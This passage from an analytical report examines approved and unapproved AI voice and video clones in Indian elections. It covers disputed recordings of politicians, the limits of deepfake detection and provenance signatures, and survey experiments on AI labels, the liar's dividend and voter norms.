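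- **Reality Defender**, another company, judged the 26-second clip "very likely fake", partly because some words were missing or garbled. It thought the 56-second clip was probably authentic because the speaker used filler words, left sentences unfinished and changed emotion in ways that were hard to fake.

All three therefore accepted the 56-second clip as authentic, which is good evidence that Thiagarajan was denying a real recording. The accent would be much weaker evidence today, because voice generators have improved a great deal since 2023. Comparing the clip with his known speech is a more durable test, but the noise limited that as well.

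In disputing the 26-second clip, Thiagarajan cited VICE's story about Tiwari's dubbed videos as an example of how misleading audio and video can be. A deepfake that the BJP had ordered thus helped a DMK minister argue that a recording released by the BJP was fake. But the clip may really have been fake, and he also cited AI songs imitating Drake and The Weeknd, so he would have had a good example even if no Indian party had ever ordered a deepfake.

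### The video of Humayun Kabir

On April 9, 2026, two weeks before West Bengal began voting, the Trinamool Congress, which then governed the state, released a video of Humayun Kabir. The party had suspended him late the previous year, and he had founded his own. According to ThePrint's *Political row in Bengal over Humayun Kabir video* (2026), a Press Trust of India report, he seems to describe a deal worth 10 billion rupees (over $100 million) to draw Muslim votes away from the Trinamool Congress and so help the BJP. He also appears to say he had already received a fifth of the money and was in touch with senior BJP leaders, including Suvendu Adhikari.

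Kabir called the video AI-generated and challenged the party to say where and when he had met any of those leaders. The news agency could not verify the recording. Reporters asked Firhad Hakim, a Trinamool minister, who had filmed it, and he replied that this was "not important". The name would have been one of the most useful things he could have told them, because whoever filmed the conversation might have had the original file. Javed (2026), in *Trinamool Releases ‘Leaked’ Video of Humayun Kabir*, reports that the clip ran for 19 minutes and that the party dated it to December 19, 2025.

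AIMIM, a party with a largely Muslim base, quickly ended its alliance with Kabir after the video appeared, according to Telangana Today's *Bengal polls* (2026). On April 17 the Calcutta High Court received a petition for an investigation into who had made and circulated the video. Telangana Today names Kabir as the petitioner, while Hindusthan Samachar's *Humayun Kabir Moves Calcutta High Court Over Sting Video Row* attributes the petition to a founding member of his party. The court was due to hear it on April 22, the day before voting began, but no ruling on the video's authenticity is widely known.

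Sarkar and Mittal write in *Electoral Integrity in the Age of Deepfakes* that later scrutiny suggested portions of the video had been altered with AI, although parts of the underlying footage appeared authentic. They do not say who examined it or how, so this is weak support for the claim. The alteration would also be hard to find with an ordinary detector. If less than 10% of the 19-minute video was fake speech, Neural Defend's detector would be a poor test, because it caught only 4% of such fakes when it gave one verdict for a whole file. Analysts would have to test the video piece by piece. A mostly genuine video could still contain a fake confession, so whether the parts about the money and the BJP were altered would matter much more than how much of the video was.

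Another politician in the state had made this defence before Kabir did. In 2024 Gangadhar Kayal, a local BJP leader, told the same court that someone had used AI to alter his voice in a sting video, according to NDTV's *BJP Leader Approaches Calcutta High Court Over Sandeshkhali "Fake" Video*.

By November 2026, an accusation that clips were AI-generated was enough for police to open a case. Abhishek Banerjee, a Trinamool politician, released clips that he said showed police filling out affidavits for a rival faction. Prokerala's *Bengal* (2026) reports that Adhikari, who had since become chief minister, said the clips were very likely AI-generated and promised a detailed investigation. Within five hours of Banerjee's press conference, police had registered an FIR against him for releasing AI-generated videos. The clips may turn out to be AI-generated, but police opened the case before the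 investigation that was supposed to establish whether they were.

### Proving approval instead

A detector cannot establish consent, but campaigns could prove which synthetic clips they approved. The strongest technical method is a digital signature. The campaign's software uses a secret key to calculate a signature from each finished file, and anyone can check that signature with the matching public key. If someone alters the video, the signature no longer matches, and a forger cannot make a valid new one without the secret key. C2PA, an industry standard for provenance data, works this way.

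A signature stored in a video file rarely survives WhatsApp, which compresses videos and usually strips out attached data. An approved clip then looks as anonymous as a malicious one. Watermarks survive better because they are part of the picture or sound, but like the metadata that India's IT Rules require, they usually identify the tool used and not who approved the clip. Das (2026), in *AI Video Shared As WB Edu Minister Bratya Basu Taking Bribe*, used Google's SynthID watermark to show that a fake sting video of a West Bengal minister was AI-generated.

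Visible labels survive compression, but anyone can copy or remove them. An impostor can write "AI-generated, approved by the BJP" across a clip in a few seconds. Labels also get lost as clips spread. The Quint traced a viral video to a YouTube channel that had labeled it as altered or synthetic, but people shared it as real and fact-checkers still had to test it.

A public register would keep proof of consent outside the video or audio file. Parties already have to keep internal records of their AI material for the Election Commission, and they could publish a copy of each approved clip with its date and the name of the person who approved it. Fact-checkers could then look up a suspicious clip even after WhatsApp had stripped its metadata, although they would need software that recognizes compressed copies. A register would work well for a speech dubbed into ten languages but badly for thousands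 of personalized greetings a day. It would also work badly for a two-way clone, because the campaign approves the clone before it composes its answers and so doesn't approve each answer. A party could also leave out clips it might want to deny.

A leader can disown an approved clip even if it is signed or registered. Bakshi boasted about the Tiwari videos and then called the BJP a victim of the technology. A signature would have shown that somebody with the party's key released them, but Tiwari could still have said that nobody asked him. To prevent that, the leader would have to sign each clip personally, which few politicians would do for every festival greeting. For dead leaders, a party's register would show only that the party approved, and the disputes are about whether the party's approval is enough.

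Official channels offer a simpler check. A voter who doubts a clip can see whether the leader's own account carries it, and a party could publish a phone number for people who doubt a call. But Sarkar and Mittal note that the Commission's guidelines mostly target official accounts, while personal accounts and private forwards are much harder to regulate. Official status does not settle every doubt, either. Citizen Lab's *Netanyahu Posts ‘Proof of Life’ Video* (2026) describes how Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, posted a video in March 2026 to disprove rumors of his death, then faced suspicions that the video was AI-generated. Approved clones avoid that problem because the politician only has to show approval, not that the footage is real.

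These methods all help with material that a politician is willing to acknowledge as theirs. A clip without a signature is not necessarily malicious, since it could be a genuine leak or an approved clip whose signature WhatsApp removed.

### Which effects anyone has measured

The detection claim is that approved cloning may give fact-checkers more synthetic clips to sort, give impostors more recordings to copy, and get listeners used to synthetic voices. No study has measured any of these three effects in India.

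The extra sorting is the most plausible, and better detectors make it more noticeable. If the earlier base-rate example used the Hindi results from social media instead of invented error rates, adding 900 authorized clips would cut the malicious share of flagged clips from about 73% to under 10%. But nobody has counted how many authorized clips fact-checkers receive. BOOM's *The Deceptive AI Tracker* lists 247 debunked claims, 89 of them involving AI voices, but doesn't separate the claims by consent. DW, the German broadcaster, calls campaign deepfakes a huge additional challenge for journalists but gives no figure for the extra work. AI fakes were scarce in Indian fact-checks and donated WhatsApp messages, which suggests that the burden was still small in 2024, though it may have grown since.

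The supply of recordings probably matters least. Sharma, Krishnagiri and colleagues (2026), in *V.O.I.C.E (Voice, Ownership, Identity, Control, Expression)*, note that many recordings of politicians and other public figures are already easy to find online. The Naples team found 50 minutes of Thiagarajan's voice in three YouTube speeches, far more than a clone needs. Approved cloning could make a difference for a little-known local politician, especially if a studio's clean recordings or finished voice model leaked. It could also interfere with the Naples method, which depends on reference speech known to be real. If a politician's channel mixes unlabeled clones with genuine speeches, analysts may compare a suspicious voice with a synthetic one.

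The effect on listeners is the hardest to judge. People recognize current synthetic speech as fake only about 69% of the time, according to a study that Selvarajan and colleagues cite, so many listeners would miss a good clone even if they had never heard an approved one. To find out whether approved calls make people worse at recognizing fakes, or less inclined to try, researchers would have to compare people who had received such calls with similar people who had not.

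Approved dubbing may already have weakened one clue that viewers can notice without software, which is a politician speaking an unexpected language. In the 2026 fraud videos of Vijay, he speaks Hindi. *The Vijay Deepfake Spoke Hindi Because Tamil Nadu Was Not the Target*, an account of the case by the detection company DuckDuckGoose, treats this as a giveaway because Tamil Nadu's government does not work in Hindi. Voters who have seen their leaders dubbed into languages those leaders do not speak have less reason to find it strange.

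## Surveys and experiments: whether voters disapprove, and whether exposure changes that

Whether approved clones have weakened the stigma against impersonation depends on what voters think, which surveys and experiments can measure but detectors and counts of posts cannot. Researchers have run most of these studies in the United States, and few of the studies cover clones that campaigns make of their own candidates.

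### An experiment on Indian voters

Neyazi, Tan and Kuru's *Campaign Deepfakes and Affective Polarization* (2025) reports a survey experiment with 1,627 respondents in India. Each read a news story, and the researchers varied how it covered campaigns' growing use of deepfakes in the 2024 general election. Reading that rival campaigns were using deepfakes did not make partisans more polarized in their feelings about coalitions, parties or leaders.

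If voters strongly condemned deepfakes, this news should have given partisans another reason to dislike their rivals. The result is therefore mild evidence that the stigma was weak, or at least that it did not hurt parties. The evidence is only mild because many partisans may already have disliked the other side too much for one article to matter, and because a sample of this size, split into two or more groups, could easily miss an effect smaller than about 0.14 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely answers spread around the average). Respondents who approved of candidates using AI tended to be less polarized, but their approval did not change how they reacted to the story.

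These respondents read about deepfakes but did not watch or hear one. No published survey or experiment seems to have tested how Indian voters react to a cloned call, an avatar or a recreated dead leader. Such research is practical in India. After the 2021 election in West Bengal, Daxecker, Fjelde and Prasad (2025), in *Misinformation, Narratives, and Intergroup Attitudes*, showed respondents a piece of political misinformation to study how it affected their attitudes to other groups.

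### Disapproval of AI outreach in the US and UK

Americans and Britons dislike hearing from a campaign's AI, but that does not make them less willing to talk to it. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 1,800 people in each country in February and March 2026. Participants named a political issue they cared about, then read about a campaign that disagreed with them and wanted to discuss it. The researchers varied whether a human or a chatbot would hold the conversation, and whether the conversation was meant to inform or persuade.

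On seven-point scales, participants rated the chatbot 0.58 points less acceptable than the human in the US and 0.55 points less in the UK, or about 0.4 standard deviations in each. They also judged the organization behind it more harshly, by 0.55 and 0.48 points. But their willingness to take part hardly differed (by 0.02 and 0.03 points), so a campaign that tracked only how many people stayed on the line would miss their disapproval.

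People seem to object to the use of AI partly because they consider it improper. Compared with an attempt to persuade, it did more to make them say that campaigns should not operate this way, but much less to make them feel that the campaign threatened their freedom to make up their own minds.

The chatbot in this study did not imitate anyone, and participants knew it was a machine. A politician's familiar voice might make such a call more welcome or make people feel tricked.

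### Whether voters distinguish flattering deepfakes from hostile ones

The closest evidence on this is an April 2024 survey of 1,199 Americans, reported in *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke, 2026). Respondents read short descriptions of ways campaigns use AI and said whether they agreed that each was "not how political campaigns should act". The table gives the share who agreed for some of the 15 uses.

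| What the campaign does | Share who saw a norm violation |
|---|---|
| Makes deepfakes that show its own candidates in a good light | 69% |
| Makes deepfakes that show opponents in a bad light | 68% |
| Places lifelike AI calls that pretend to come from the candidate or a volunteer | 64% |
| Makes funny or fanciful AI pictures of its own candidates | 57% |
| Writes emails, speeches and policy documents with AI | 55% |
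| Plans door-to-door canvassing with AI | 48% |

Respondents condemned flattering deepfakes of a campaign's own candidates as often as hostile deepfakes of opponents. This is evidence against the idea that people naturally judge impersonation by whether the person shown agreed to it. It also supports one premise of the erosion argument, that people see approved and unapproved deepfakes as the same kind of behavior.

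But the question did not say that the candidate had approved the flattering deepfakes or that they carried a label. An earlier version of the study, *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024), gives the exact wording, which describes them as convincing and "often impressing even discerning viewers". Respondents may have been condemning the deception of voters, which both kinds of deepfake can involve. They also disliked AI in general, since nearly half objected even to its use for planning canvassing routes. A better question would describe the same clip twice, once with the politician's permission and once without.

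### Whether parties pay for deceptive AI

Disapproval restrains campaigns only if it hurts them. In June 2024 Jungherr and colleagues recruited 4,451 Americans, split almost equally between Democrats, Republicans and independents. Some read about deceptive uses of AI by Democratic candidates, some read about such uses by Republicans, and a control group read nothing. Partisans who read about their own party were more likely to see a norm violation, but they did not rate the party any less favorably. Independents did not lower their ratings of the party they read about either, and statistical tests ruled out a substantial drop in any of the groups.

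People wanted the government to act instead. In a separate experiment with 1,985 Americans, 38% of those who read about deceptive campaign uses supported a complete halt to AI development and use, compared with 29% of the control group. These voters still held the norm as a personal opinion, but they did not enforce it against the parties that broke it. On Bicchieri's account, such a norm is fragile because campaigns learn that nobody will punish them for breaking it.

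This seems to conflict with the finding that chatbot outreach made people think worse of the organization behind it. The results probably differ because participants in the chatbot study were judging an unnamed campaign, while most Americans have long had firm opinions about the Democrats and Republicans. In India, using a clone may therefore be riskier for a local politician like Rathore than for Modi or the BJP, because many voters know little else about him.

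### What labels cost the candidate

Indian campaigns must label synthetic material, and they have less reason to comply if the label loses them votes. Scott Brennen and colleagues at New York University tested the effect of AI labels in 2024 by showing more than 1,000 people political ads by fictional candidates, some with AI disclaimers. Brennen said in Marketplace's *AI labels on digital political ads might backfire on candidates, research shows* (2024), "We saw AI labels hurt candidates that use generative AI."

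Participants rated candidates less trustworthy and less appealing when their ads carried an AI disclaimer, according to Slashdot's *AI Disclaimers in Political Ads Backfire on Candidates, Study Finds*. In attack ads, the disclaimer hurt the attacker more than the target, and participants rated the target as more trustworthy and appealing. Yet participants in both parties wanted a disclaimer whenever an ad used AI, even for something harmless.

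The penalty may come mainly from the disclaimer rather than from how the ad looks or sounds. When the foundation of the American Association of Political Consultants put AI disclaimers on both real and synthetic videos, viewers became more mistrustful even when the ad contained no AI, according to Campaigns & Elections' *AI Disclaimers on Campaign Ads Are Sowing Mistrust, Study Finds*. Consultants have an interest in weaker disclosure laws, but research outside politics has found a similar effect. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) summarizes 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann, in which people who disclosed their use of AI were trusted less, whether the disclosure was voluntary or compulsory.

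Labels do much less to weaken the message itself:

- *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) tested AI-written arguments about public policy on 1,601 Americans. The messages moved opinions by an average of 9.74 percentage points, and telling readers that an AI had written them made no significant difference.
- In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), support for a policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 after a conversation with an unlabelled chatbot and by 13.1 points after one with a labelled chatbot. Nearly everyone (97.8%) remembered the label afterwards, so they had not overlooked it. It did not make them feel noticeably colder toward the chatbot either.
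- Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, did find an effect in a nationally representative sample of 3,861 people. An AI label made a news article about a proposed policy seem less accurate, but had few wider effects.

Voters can thus accept an argument and still think less of the candidate who used AI to make it. The candidate's reputation usually matters more to a campaign than whether voters accept the argument, so these results suggest that honest labelling hurts the campaign.

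A campaign that cares only about votes will label a clip if the label would lose it fewer votes than exposure would, multiplied by the probability of exposure. The experiments by Brennen's team measured how much labels hurt candidates. Nobody seems to have measured what a candidate loses when voters discover an unlabelled clone, but Jungherr and colleagues found that parties lost almost nothing when people read about outright deception. If Indian voters react similarly, hiding the AI is the better choice for such a campaign, especially on WhatsApp, where exposure is unlikely. Gueorguieva and colleagues suggest that American candidates might start to label more to avoid a public backlash, but that would require the backlash against hidden AI to be worse than the reaction to the label.

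American political consultants evidently recognize an ethical norm of disclosing AI use, which may lead them to disclose it even though doing so could hurt their clients. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* reports how they judged ads made entirely with AI. Among consultants working for Republicans, 68% considered such an ad ethical with disclosure and 20% without. Among Democratic consultants, the figures were 56% and 11%.

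There is also some evidence that labels may teach people to check where a clip came from. *Unspectacular Feed* cites a study of news articles in which detailed disclosures about AI use and human oversight led readers to check sources more often. The disclosures also made readers trust the articles less and feel less inclined to subscribe, although they had said they preferred the detail. A publisher or party that used such labels would therefore damage its own reputation while teaching the public to check sources.

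### Whether calling a real recording fake works

*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2025) reports five experiments, with over 15,000 American adults, on the tactic of calling a real scandal fake. Participants read a report or watched a video of a real scandal in which one of four politicians had said something offensive or embarrassing. Most of the experiments compared the politician staying silent with the politician calling the story fake. In one version of the denial, the politician stressed that nobody can know what is true anymore, and in another, the politician blamed opponents.

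When the scandal was reported in writing, both versions of the denial raised support for the politician. Across the experiments, the increase was 0.17 standard deviations when the denial stressed uncertainty and 0.21 when it blamed opponents. In the February 2021 experiment, the share of participants who opposed the politician fell from 44% to between 32% and 34%. Even supporters of the other party became more favorable. The denials also won more support than an apology did, although they did not consistently make people doubt the scandal. In a further experiment, fact-checking eliminated the gain in support.

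Video was much harder to deny. Calling a video a deepfake brought no significant benefit in three of four comparisons. The exception was in November 2022, when blaming opponents raised support by 0.14 standard deviations.

Chesney and Citron predicted that the liar's dividend would grow as people learned about deepfakes. The share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes fell from 22% in February 2021 to 8% in November 2022, but the denial that stressed uncertainty, which should have benefited most, still failed against video. The later experiment took place just after the US midterm elections, when partisan feelings were probably stronger, which could explain why blaming opponents worked better.

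A smaller German study seems to contradict these results. In *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026) showed 182 people, most of them students, a genuine video of one of two American state politicians slurring their words during a speech. Participants then read a statement in which the politician either apologized or called the video a deepfake. Those who read the deepfake claim rated the politician's leadership 1.22 points higher on a seven-point scale than those who read the apology, a very large difference.

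Most of the 1.22-point difference probably reflects the harm done by apologizing. An apology for being drunk at work confirms that the politician was drunk, while Schiff and colleagues compared video denials with silence, which confirms nothing. Grohmann and colleagues estimated that only 0.20 points came from participants believing that the video was fake. Still, participants who read the denial were more likely to think that someone had manipulated the video. They took part in early 2024, more than a year after the last American test, and had probably never seen the politicians before, both of which would make a deepfake claim more believable.

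These experiments used text and video, but the best-known disputed recordings of Palanivel Thiagarajan were audio. Audio could fall between the two, since listeners hear the voice but cannot see the speaker.

A Sudanese case suggests that politicians who dismiss genuine footage as AI-generated can convince almost no one. Mubarak Ardol tried this in July 2023, arguing that opponents could easily get samples of his voice. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) analyzed the public's comments and found that only 1.9% expressed trust in his statement and a belief that AI was involved. People who reply to politicians online are not typical voters, so this is weaker evidence than an experiment.

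None of these studies tested an excuse that authorized cloning makes possible, that somebody misused the politician's own clone. Researchers could test it by telling half the participants, before presenting the scandal, that the politician's campaign had used a clone. This might make the denial more believable, or it might remind voters that the politician already puts out synthetic speech.

### The missing experiment

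To test the stigma claim directly, researchers would show people authorized deepfakes and then measure how those people judge an unauthorized one. The experiment would need at least three randomly assigned groups. Nobody appears to have published one, in India or elsewhere.

| What participants see first | Prediction if approved use weakens the norm | Prediction if open use sharpens it |
|---|---|---|
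| Real footage of politicians, with no deepfakes | Baseline | Baseline |
| The same messages as authorized deepfakes, labelled as synthetic and approved | Milder condemnation than the baseline | Stronger condemnation of the clip made without permission |
| The same authorized deepfakes without labels | Milder condemnation, perhaps the mildest | Little change |

Participants who see unlabelled clips may not realize that the clips are synthetic. The researchers should tell half of that group afterwards that the clips were authorized deepfakes. This would separate the effect of seeing deepfakes from the effect of knowing that respectable politicians use them.

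Everyone would then watch a deepfake of another politician and be told that the politician had not given permission. Some participants should see a hostile clip and others a flattering one, such as a false endorsement, to test whether people care about consent even when the clip does no obvious damage. A scandal video would be a good choice for the hostile clip. Dan (2025), in *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat*, found in an experiment with 2,085 participants that fake videos of sex, corruption or prejudice scandals damaged reputations, while text-only versions did not.

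Spreading a new fake scandal about a real candidate shortly before an election would be unethical, so an Indian study could use actors playing fictional candidates instead. Barari, Lucas and Munger (2025) used a professional actor to make the deepfakes for *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*.

In line with Bicchieri's theory, the survey should ask participants what they think of the clip, what share of other voters they think would condemn it, and whether they expect anyone to punish its maker. Researchers could pay participants for accurately guessing others' answers, which would discourage them from repeating their own opinion. Researchers should also measure behavior, such as whether participants report or forward the clip.

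Participants could also judge an ordinary deception, such as a real video with a false caption, to test whether any effect is limited to synthetic impersonation. If people who had seen authorized deepfakes became more tolerant of the miscaptioned video too, the clips would have made them more cynical about politics in general.

The same experiment could test the claim about detection. Some participants would watch the unauthorized clip without a warning, then say whether they thought it was real and whether they would check it.

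The sample would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations between two groups, researchers need about 15.7/*d*² people in each. Detecting an effect of 0.2, roughly what Schiff and colleagues found for written scandals, would take about 390 people per group. Detecting an effect of 0.1 would take about 1,570 per group, or more than 4,700 for three groups. Neyazi and colleagues' whole sample would barely fill one of those groups. If a third of the participants missed the label, as Bhati missed Rathore's disclosure, the average effect would shrink by a third and each group would have to be more than twice as large.

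### From one viewing to years of exposure

Even a well-designed survey would provide little evidence about habituation, because the erosion argument concerns what happens after people have received dozens of approved messages and noticed that nobody objects, which they can't learn from a single clip. Jungherr and colleagues similarly warn that repeated violations without consequences could gradually undermine trust in elections, even though a single description did not do so in their own study.

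Repeated exposure does not always make people more tolerant. PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* describes an experiment in which American participants thought even less of a politician after seeing a hostile deepfake twice. But two viewings of one clip are much less exposure than a campaign involves, and the experiment measured opinions of the politician, not of whoever made the deepfake.

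*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) shows that longer studies are possible. Researchers enrolled 4,423 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota and paid them to use an online platform and answer weekly surveys. In each group, 81% completed the final survey. A similar Indian study could send participants approved greetings and dubbed speeches for two months, then ask them to judge an unauthorized clip. But the American researchers had to invite 4.97 million voters to get their sample, so fewer than one in a thousand took part. Eight weeks is also short compared with the six years since the Tiwari videos.

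After those six years, the group that sees no authorized deepfakes during an Indian experiment will probably have seen some already. If that exposure had already weakened the norm, one more clip might make no difference, and researchers could wrongly conclude that exposure is harmless. It would help to ask the same people the same questions before and after each of the seven state elections due in 2027, and compare voters who received many authorized deepfakes with those who received few. This comparison would be less conclusive than an experiment, because campaigns choose whom to contact.

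### Why results from the US, UK and Germany may not apply to India

Language is the most obvious difference. An American usually hears nothing from a candidate's clone that the candidate could not have said in person, but a dub may let a Tamil speaker understand a Hindi-speaking leader. That benefit could make Indian voters more tolerant of approved dubs but not of fakes. None of the Western studies offered participants a comparable benefit.

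Labels may also work differently in India. Western participants mostly read them on a screen, in a survey that paid them to read carefully. Many Indian voters get their messages by phone or on WhatsApp, and Shukla doubts that most people understand what the labels mean. A label that people do not understand cannot hurt the candidate much or protect the listener.

Party loyalties differ too. The finding that American parties lose no favorability comes from a polarized two-party system. Indian voters often choose among several parties, and alliances change between elections, so a voter offended by a deepfake may have a more acceptable alternative, which would make punishment more likely. But Jungherr and colleagues speculate that deceptive AI might provoke less backlash in Asian democracies, where they think campaign norms may be more permissive. They offer no data, and the one Indian experiment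 did not measure condemnation of deepfakes directly.

Western research also has no good equivalent of the deepfake in which the late Karunanidhi praises his son. American and British participants have judged chatbots, fictional candidates and living politicians. We can't infer from their answers whether a DMK supporter sees a recreated leader as an impersonation, a tribute or something closer to a campaign poster.
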